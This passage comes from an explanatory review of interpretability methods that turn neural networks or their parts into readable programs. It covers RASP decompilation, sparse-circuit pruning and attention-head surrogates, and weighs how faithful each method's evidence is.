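next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their binary digits from right to left. It first reads 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0, adds the carry, outputs 0 and carries 1 again. Finally it reads 0 and 0 and outputs 1. The result is 100, or 4.

Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network, whose hidden state could drift away from the four clusters on longer sequences.

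MIPS solved 32 of the 62 benchmark tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, tested in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and neither solved 19 of the tasks. These scores do not show that MIPS was better at finding programs, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only a single short example, while each network trained on at least 40 million. Michaud and colleagues conclude only that the two approaches complement each other. They excluded tasks on which no network reached 100% accuracy, so MIPS's success rate applies only to tasks that recurrent networks can learn.

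MIPS failed in two main ways. In some networks, noise blurred the clusters, so the table contained a few wrong entries and no short formula fitted it. In others, including those trained on the majority tasks, where the network must output the number that has appeared most often so far, the hidden state held continuous quantities that do not reduce to whole numbers. A short program for majority exists, so these failures reflect limits of the method.

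### A language with the operations of a transformer

Transformers process all positions of a sequence in parallel, so a Python loop describes them poorly. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, the number of layers and heads in a RASP program generally matched what trained transformers needed for tasks such as sorting.

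Transformers compiled from RASP programs use only hard attention, in which a head selects positions outright instead of weighting them by degree, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The method of Huang and colleagues works in the opposite direction, on transformers that learned their weights by ordinary training. They call it decompilation, and their dialect of the language D-RASP. It has four main operations:

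- `select` gives a score to every pair of positions
- `aggregate` uses the scores to take a weighted average over positions
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head. The third operation corresponds to an MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position separately. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token at each position and the position's index.

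`select` scores positions $i$ and $j$ as $q(i)^\top A\, k(j)$, where $q$ and $k$ are variables and $A$ is a matrix stored in the program. If $A$ is the identity matrix and both variables are tokens, the score is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The program can then use `k == q` in place of the matrix.

### An exact translation with millions of lines

Huang and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, a D-RASP program can reproduce a transformer exactly. A transformer represents each position as a sum of vectors, starting with one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it expands into four parts: token with token, token with place, place with token, and place with place. Each part becomes one `select` line, and the proof continues in this way through every layer.

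The obstacle is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by dividing it by its own standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the sum no longer splits into separate parts. The proof therefore assumes that a fixed scale can replace the divisor:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's components, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\gamma'$ are learned constants. The translation is exact if the replacement changes nothing. In practice, Huang and colleagues train $\gamma'$ and check how well the altered network matches the original.

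The translated program is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path information can take through the network. If $v$ variables enter a layer with $H$ heads, the layer needs $Hv^2$ `select` lines and $Hv$ `aggregate` lines, and it passes on $2(1+H)v$ variables. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. The complete program grows from 56 lines for a one-layer network to 16,201,616 for a four-layer one, and about 16 million of those are `select` lines in the fourth layer.

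### Shrinking the program

Most of these lines have almost no effect on the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}\big) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

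which is the usual trade-off between fidelity and length. Pruning starts with connections between whole components and only then moves on to individual paths and `select` terms, so nobody has to write out the full program. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, pruning reduces both programs, the one with 56 lines and the one with 16 million, to the same three lines.

The next step replaces what remains with entries from a library of primitives, which are simple operations with readable names, such as `k == q-1`, which selects the previous position. A replacement stays only if the program still matches the network well enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

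The other operations keep a matrix or a small neural network, which a person has to interpret by looking at its inputs and outputs. A line count does not reflect the size of these components. In the sorting program, a single `select` line contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or at least 22,500 entries. The entries follow a simple pattern, though, in which numbers slightly larger than the current one get the highest scores.

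Huang and colleagues also split MLPs with several inputs into single-input MLPs trained to reproduce the network's outputs. These single-input MLPs are behavioural surrogates, so the claim that the program mirrors the network is weaker for them than for parts taken directly from the weights.

A decompilation succeeds if the program matches the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold by common sense. It is more lenient for tasks with a single scored answer. For example, if the task is to report which of two bits is more common, a constant program would match the network about half the time. On average, the final programs match their networks on 95% of inputs.

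### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. Slightly simplified, its program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(a2)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the network has to copy the list 14, 23, 6 after a separator. For each position, the first two lines store the preceding token in `a1`, so the position of 23 stores 14 and the position of 6 stores 23. When the network has just written 23, the third line finds a position whose stored token is 23, which is the position of 6. The fourth line fetches the token there, and the last two lines turn it into the prediction.

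Separate rules in the `select` matrices make the program begin with the first number, and the bias makes it stop when there is nothing left to copy. The program works only because the task excludes repeats. If 23 appeared twice in the list, followed by 6 and later by 9, the program would average 6 and 9 and have no way to select the right one.

This is the induction circuit that researchers had found by hand in language models, but here the method produced the program automatically. LaCoCo Lab's *Decompiling Transformers* also notes that the program applies to lists of any length, while a circuit usually applies to one prompt template and one input length.

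Another program shows how a transformer can count even though its attention heads only take averages. The network reads strings of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and lists which symbols may come next. Its program first calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers among the symbols so far. The start marker appears once, so its share is one divided by the number of symbols. An opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four brackets are unclosed, which the program tests by checking whether the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers.

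### Which networks decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work only for networks that still do the task on longer inputs, because earlier theoretical work had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program. For each task, they kept the network that did best on longer inputs, so the results come from favourable cases.

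On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and several kinds of copying, at least one network generalised to longer inputs and was successfully decompiled into a program. On the other three, which were binary addition, copying with repeated symbols, and parity (determining whether the number of ones is even), no network generalised to longer inputs and none was successfully decompiled.

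Of the 31 networks for the algorithmic tasks, the 13 that handle longer inputs are also the only ones that decompile. But ten of the other 18 are snapshots from just two training runs, so they provide less evidence than ten independently trained networks would.

The other tasks were 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule such as "no three zeros in a row". Networks for 14 of these languages handled longer inputs, and those for nine of the 14 were successfully decompiled. Networks for the remaining three languages failed on longer inputs and were not successfully decompiled.

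Repeating the training from different random starting points gives a more mixed picture. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of eight tasks, with these results:

| Task | Decompiled | Cope with longer inputs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
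| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Three interleaved strings of bits | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 80 networks, 56 were decompiled and 56 handled longer inputs. The two properties clearly tend to occur together, but at least three networks were decompiled and did not handle longer inputs, and at least three others handled longer inputs but were not decompiled.

The ten networks for the most-frequent-symbol task all gave the same program, although pruning left seven different sets of connections. A D-RASP program does not record which head or layer carries out a step, so networks can implement the same program in different heads or layers.

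### Does a failed search rule out a short program?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that did not decompile rely on entangled mechanisms that no short program describes. They also acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if layer normalisation cannot be made linear or the MLPs cannot be split. Their results show that it does miss some short programs, at least if the program only has to match the network's outputs.

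The clearest case is the network for brackets nested at most three deep, which did not decompile although it made no errors at any tested length. Changing "four times" to "three times" in the program for depth four gives the correct answers for depth three, so the changed program would match this network on essentially every test input. The network for strings without three zeros in a row also made no errors, and a program for this task has to check only the last two symbols. In both cases, decompilation did not produce the short behavioural surrogate that exists, but the networks may still compute their answers in some other way.

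The failures may also stem from how Huang and colleagues scored the programs, which had to match each network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. Some networks give erratic answers on the longer inputs, and no short program would reproduce those answers. To test this explanation, they took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but at most 50.8% accurate on the longest, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. They could then decompile three of the six, although the resulting programs would not match these networks on longer inputs.

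For the other three, the match rate was close to zero as soon as the fixed scale replaced layer normalisation. Short programs could still match these networks. If a network is right on 99.4% of short inputs, any correct program for the task would match it on about 99.4% of them. For example, one of the six is a partly trained network for copying lists without repeats, and the six-line program above should match it on nearly all short inputs.

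In a further test, Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections. Most of the networks that had not decompiled still needed a large share of their connections to match their original outputs. This is evidence that some networks really are more entangled, and it makes it less likely that the linear assumption alone caused the failures. But the test used a single pruning algorithm, and a better one might find sparser versions of the same networks.

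Showing that no program exists requires a proof. For one of the 17 languages, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, earlier theoretical work implies that no C-RASP program is correct on all inputs. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, without `pos` and with rounded numbers, expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The network for this language did not decompile, as the theory predicts. However, it made no errors on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and the theory does not rule out a program that works up to that length.

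### Networks designed for extraction

The Discrete Transformer avoids some of these problems by changing the network instead of the extraction method. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a shared vector, where different pieces of information overlap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this vector with a growing list of separate numbers. Attention heads can only copy numbers from one position to another, and each small MLP reads only two numbers from the list and adds one new number to it.

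At the start of training, every part reads a weighted mixture of the available numbers. A temperature setting then falls gradually from 10 to 0.1, which pushes each mixture towards a single choice. By the end, each part reads specific inputs, so the weights show how the program's parts are connected.

Zhang and colleagues used validation data to test whether each attention head always looks a fixed number of positions back, or picks the largest or smallest value among recent positions. Heads that fitted neither hypothesis had no effect on the output. For each small MLP, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. Each formula is therefore a behavioural surrogate for one small part, but the connections between the parts come from the network itself.

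For a network that computes the parity of the last two bits, the extracted code uses the current bit $x$ and the previous bit $y$ as follows:

$$m = 3.57\,(x - 0.41)(y - 0.41) - 0.61$$
$$\text{output} = -0.56\,m + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,y$$

Multiplying this out gives about $0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$, which rounds to $x + y - 2xy$. The rounded formula equals 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The raw formula corresponds more directly to what the network's parts compute, but most readers would recognise parity only in the simplified one.

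The Discrete Transformer's extracted programs reached 100% accuracy on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their worst result was 2%, on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. MIPS had reached 100% on 21 of the same 24 tasks, but it cannot handle continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The Discrete Transformer's programs had only small errors on five tasks with such quantities. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, so the benchmark favours their method. The accuracies compare the programs' outputs with the correct answers rather than with the network's outputs, so they measure fidelity only where the network is nearly always right.

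To see how the network's size affects the program, Zhang and colleagues varied the architecture on three tasks and trained three networks for each combination. Some networks were too small for the task and produced no valid program. One layer with two heads and one MLP was enough for all three tasks, and from that size upwards extraction succeeded every time in the reported tests. But larger networks gave longer programs, measured here in lines of Python:

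| Network | Sum of last two | Spring motion | Parity of last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 2 heads, 1 MLP | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| 2 layers, 4 heads and 4 MLPs each | 60 | 74 | 59 |
| 4 layers, 4 heads and 4 MLPs each | 78 | 96 | 85 |
| Same, with a penalty on output weights | 22 | 34 | 42 |

The extra lines come mostly from redundant parts, such as several heads that all fetch the previous number. Adding a penalty on the output weights during training removes most of this redundancy. The length of an extracted program therefore depends on the network's redundancy as well as the task's difficulty. It also depends on the programming language. Even adding two numbers takes 22 lines of Python, most of which set up arrays, so these figures are not comparable with D-RASP line counts.

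The method works only on networks designed for it, so it belongs with the inherently interpretable models. The design also limits what the network can compute. Each head copies one number and each MLP combines two, so a calculation that draws on many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Most of the experiments used sequences of only ten items.

A network's design can determine which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally uses arithmetic in an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned to find the larger number with an attention head that picks the largest recent value. Each program is faithful to its own network, but neither is evidence of how an ordinary transformer finds a maximum.

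### Language models that read weights

Large language models can sometimes turn weights into code without any special method. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol decompiled a network that plays the Atari game Breakout, and its program matched the network in every game state. But GPT-6 Astra had written that network and set only 4% of its weights, which makes it much easier to read than a trained one. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested Astra more broadly with WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks in which a model builds, changes or analyses small networks. Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data, and 228 depended on how a network behaves on real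 data that Astra could not see, such as held-out photographs. In many of the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had relied on an unchecked assumption. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 also fills gaps with prior knowledge. It correctly grouped an image classifier's outputs but named them in the standard order of a well-known dataset, so every name was wrong after Ahmed changed the order. Newer models are improving quickly. On 30 WEBench instances from tasks where GPT-6 Astra had done worst, it passed 13 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29.

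## Programs that replace parts of a language model

A researcher can keep a surrogate short by restricting the part of the network it imitates, as well as the inputs. In a language model, that part might be a single component, such as an attention head, or the circuit the model uses for one task. This approach works on larger models than the small transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled, but the program covers only one step of the computation, and the network still computes the steps before and after it.

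### Scoring a program against an attention head

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. In models that read from left to right, it compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

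The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, each of length $d_k$. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights for token $i$. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' values and passes the result to the rest of the model.

Hayes and colleagues search for a Python function that takes only the text and returns a matrix $\hat{A}$ close to $A$. They measure closeness by Intersection-over-Union (IoU):

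$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose that a head produces the matrix $A$ below for the three tokens of "The cat sat", and that a program always attends to the first token:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

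The smaller entries at each position add up to 2.5 and the larger ones to 3.5, so the IoU is about 0.71. Because every row in both matrices adds up to 1, a program that puts a share $m$ of the attention in the right place has an IoU of $m/(2-m)$. Here $m$ is 83%, and an IoU of 0.70 corresponds to an $m$ of about 82%.

The program in this example scores 0.71 without using the words. Part of that score is guaranteed, because the first token can attend only to itself, so every program gets the first row right. Many heads in real language models also put most of their weight on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink and often interpret it as a way for a head to contribute very little. A program that always picks the first token would therefore be a hard baseline to beat. Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with randomly chosen tokens and with uniform attention, which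 are probably easier to beat.

### Writing one program per head

Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention matrices of four models on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language. For each head, they kept the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights, listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a function that reproduces the pattern. The functions can call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries that analyse grammar. In the sample prompt, for a head in GPT-2's first layer, "me" attends to itself with a weight of 0.999 and "followed" to itself with 0.998. A function that makes every token attend to itself would fit these examples well.

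Hayes and colleagues then showed Claude the sentences on which its function had scored best and worst, and Claude wrote one revision. They kept whichever version scored higher on held-out sentences. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in the four models, for about $150. Finally, they pooled the programs and gave each head the one with the highest IoU, even if Claude had written it for a different head.

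These are the mean scores for the three models that read from left to right:

| Model | Heads | Head's own program | Best program, appendix | Best program, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not measured | not given | 0.79 |

The mean fit in the main text differs from the one in the appendix by 0.07 or 0.08, and Hayes and colleagues do not explain why. The mean of 79% for Llama-3B is also doubtful. The abstract gives 70% as the highest median, so the better half of the heads would have to average at least 88%, yet the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as "generally moderate" compared with the matches in GPT-2.

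In the main text, the programs fit larger models better. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this is because heads in larger models are more specialised. Another possible reason is that there are more than 600 programs to choose from for each of TinyLlama and Llama-3B, but 144 for GPT-2, and the best program in a larger pool tends to score higher. The programs fit the fourth model, BERT, worst. Its heads attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

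When programs were chosen from the whole pool, a head's best program was one written for another head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Only about six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama kept their own program. Shuffling the programs at random among a model's heads would give about one head its best program, so in TinyLlama, studying a head's attention produced the best program for that head no more often than chance. A high score shows that some program in a large pool has a similar pattern, but not that Claude worked out what the head does from its data.

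### Running the model with programs in place of heads

A program that resembles a head's attention might still miss details that affect the model's predictions, so Hayes and colleagues substituted the programs for heads in the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a 16% increase would raise it to 11.6. The test texts and the texts used to write the programs both came from TinyStories.

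They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations and cause and effect. Accuracy did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads. They conclude that the method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads.

The deletion baseline does not support such a strong conclusion. On the six benchmarks, deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Over most of the range in which programs appear to preserve the models' abilities, these two models do not need the heads. Some models improved slightly after a few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues compare to the effect of pruning. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven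 percentage points, and a small loss could go unnoticed.

Perplexity gives better evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, replacement did better only after about a quarter of the heads. Hayes and colleagues think that the heads with the highest IoU scores are mostly attention sinks, which contribute little to the model. If so, replacing those heads first favours the programs, because many of them are easy to imitate for that same reason.

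Another control gave each head a program from the wrong category. Hayes and colleagues had sorted the programs into six categories, such as programs that attend to the first token and programs that follow grammar. Replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. With a quarter of the heads replaced, TinyLlama scored 48% on a benchmark with two possible answers per question, no better than guessing. The choice of program therefore matters, but this control is a weak test because wrong programs do far more damage than deleting the heads.

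The six categories also overlap. Hayes and colleagues required the average attention patterns of any two categories to have an IoU below 0.4, and none of the three models met this requirement. Some of the "wrong" programs were therefore similar to the right ones, which probably made the control look less harmful than it should have. So the overlap does not weaken the comparison with the chosen programs, but it does weaken any description of a model by how many heads it has of each type.

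Even a perfect program would replace only a head's attention pattern, so it would show which tokens the head attends to but not what information it copies from them. The head's value and output weights and all the MLPs would remain neural. In GPT-2, the query and key weights of all 144 heads make up about 14 million of 124 million parameters, so replacing a quarter of the heads would remove about 3% of the model's parameters.

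The programs work from the raw text, while an attention head works from the numbers that earlier layers have computed, so the programs don't mirror how a head finds its pattern. A program that calls spaCy to find the subject of a sentence also relies on another trained model, which its few lines of code do not show. These programs are behavioural surrogates for single components, even though researchers test them inside the network.

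### Formulas for the layers between

MLPs have no attention pattern to imitate, so researchers look for formulas instead. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) records an MLP's inputs and outputs and uses symbolic regression to find a short formula for each output. Replacing one to seven of a language model's MLP layers with such formulas made the model 2% to 19% faster but raised its perplexity.

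An MLP in a language model handles too many numbers for the search, so Tan and colleagues first compress them, and this compression caused most of that damage. At most settings, compression alone raised perplexity almost as much as compression and formulas together. The formulas therefore imitate the compressed layer well, but they are harder to read than formulas in physics because their variables are mixtures of the model's internal numbers and have no obvious meaning.

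### Pruning a model down to one task

A single component rarely completes a task alone. Researchers can delete parts of a model until only those needed for one task remain, which together are called a circuit. In ordinary models, these circuits are usually large and tangled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

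They trained the models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept during the first half of training, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to end a string with a single or double quotation mark, and another is to remember whether a variable is a set or a string.

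For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons and channels, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. The algorithm uses trainable gates, as Huang and colleagues do, but puts them on nodes instead of connections and balances the number of open gates against the error on the task. A closed gate fixes its node at the node's average value over the training data. The standard target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

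Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The length of an explanation for the same task therefore depends on how the network organises its computation. But the algorithm optimises for correct answers rather than agreement with the original model, so a low loss alone shows that a small circuit is accurate on the task, not that it is faithful to the model. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary by deleting it and leaving everything else in place, and the model did much worse on the task.

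They studied three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple:

| Task | Size of the circuit | All connections of its main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

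The last column counts the edges that link the circuit's main parts to the whole network. The quotation-mark circuit has 41 such edges but uses only 9, and the other 32 may serve other tasks. As *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, one weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a circuit for one task only partly explains what its weights do.

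### Reading a circuit as an algorithm

The quotation-mark circuit works in two steps. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron as its key and that of the second as its value. The last token thus attends to the opening mark and copies its type. In Python, this is roughly:

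```
kind = {'("': 1, "('": -1}
votes = [kind[t] for t in tokens if t in kind]
return '")' if sum(votes) > 0 else "')"
```

The condition `t in kind` corresponds to the first neuron, and the values 1 and −1 correspond to the second. An opening parenthesis and quotation mark appear together because they form a single token in the training code.

The list circuit determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by a single bracket among 10.

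Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list would make it write two closing brackets. Both predictions were correct. The failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model and even in ordinary models of similar ability. These tests are stronger evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because nobody had used the long lists or the comments to find it.

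### How pruning can mislead

Other circuits may be less faithful to the model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then tested a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home" with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. A good language model would not do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes.

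Pruning most of a network can evidently create a computation that the original network never performed. In the circuit for "she" and "he", the original attention head attends strongly to the name, while the pruned head attends equally to every token. The pruned head still works because its remaining values are large only for names. In other circuits, Drori found nodes whose meaning changed, including one that distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

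Pruning can also produce a circuit that follows the wrong rule when several rules fit the data. Drori used sentences with two names, in which the final "him" or "her" should match the first name. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also give the right pronoun by reversing the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random settings, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from these 77 runs were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences.

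Drori's version of the method sets deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's sets them to their average. Using zero gives smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Layer normalisation also contributes to the problem. Pruning weakens the signal, and the final normalisation amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer. With the normalisation fixed at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

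### Turning a circuit into code with a proof

The Python version of the quotation-mark circuit above is a translation by hand. The post *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) describes a way to automate this step for circuits from OpenAI's sparse models:

1. Choose a finite set of inputs, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small vocabulary.
2. Train a tiny neural network to match the circuit on every one of them.
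3. Search for a matching program in a small language of counters, switches and thresholds.
4. Ask a solver to prove that the program and the tiny network agree on the whole set, or to find an input on which they differ.

The post lists quotation marks and bracket depth as working examples. Six months later, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reported that both programs matched all the examples used to select them, but that the solver verified only the bracket program on the full set. The solver found that, given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the quotation-mark program chose a double mark while the circuit chose a single one. The program seems to be right by the task's own standard, so it may be less faithful to the circuit because it is more accurate.

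The proof shows only that the program matches the tiny network. Someone also has to check that the tiny network matches the circuit, and Drori's results show why the circuit may not match the model. The solver also adds little to the comparison between the program and the circuit. To confirm that the tiny network matches the circuit everywhere, a researcher has to run the circuit on every input, and could then compare the program's answers with the circuit's directly. Somani acknowledges that listing the inputs is enough to compare answers on a finite set, and uses the solver for further questions, such as whether small changes to the circuit's internal numbers could change an answer.

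### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build leading models this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert each model's internal numbers into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that researchers can sometimes use a circuit in a sparse model to find a related signal in an ordinary one.

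Somani worked directly on an ordinary model, a variant of GPT-2 with 144 attention heads and no layer normalisation. The task was again to close a quotation, tested on 1,280 prompts, and two heads seemed to matter most. Somani replaced both with short programs that use only the identities and positions of tokens. Hayes and colleagues accept a program if its attention overlaps enough with the head's, whereas Somani requires the model to give the right answer on every prompt. In an earlier test on a tiny model, programs preserved every answer even though their choice of tokens overlapped with the heads' by only 0.69 to 0.88.

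With both heads deleted as a baseline, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%) correctly, because it had a backup route. Installing the programs and changing nothing else raised the count to 1,257. Retraining the whole model brought the score to 100%, but the programs were unnecessary, because the model gave the same answers without them.

Somani then froze everything except the weights that pass on the programs' results, so that training could not build a way around the programs. The model again answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary. The remaining circuit runs from the token embeddings through one MLP and one program to the answer, and it is provably correct on all 1,280 prompts. Somani does not claim that the original head worked like the program. The proof applies to the rebuilt model, so it does not establish how the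 original model closed quotations.

A very similar task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, did not allow such a small circuit. It requires the same operation of finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani found a circuit that was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second attempt with more prompts was right on 255 of 256 new ones. The third was right on all 512 new prompts but used all 144 of the model's heads. A six-line program could do either task, so the difference comes from how this model distributes the computation. A short behavioural surrogate for a narrow task therefore does not guarantee a small circuit.

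## Whether a surrogate still matches the network outside its task

People usually also use a program surrogate on inputs that its builders did not test. They reason that the program matches the network on the task distribution $D$ and the new inputs resemble those in $D$, so the program will match the network on the new inputs too. The evidence for the first premise is usually an average, which can hide systematic failures. The second premise depends on what "resemble" means, and the two standard ways of measuring resemblance give weak guarantees.

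### What an average can hide

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) studied circuits for prompts such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Even a circuit trained to match the model's full output distribution had this weakness.

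Such a gap matters more when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of prompts, and a program matches it on 99% of those prompts and 30% of the rest. The two then agree on about 96% of prompts overall. On harder prompts, where the model is right only half the time, agreement drops to just under 65%, even if the 99% and 30% stay the same.

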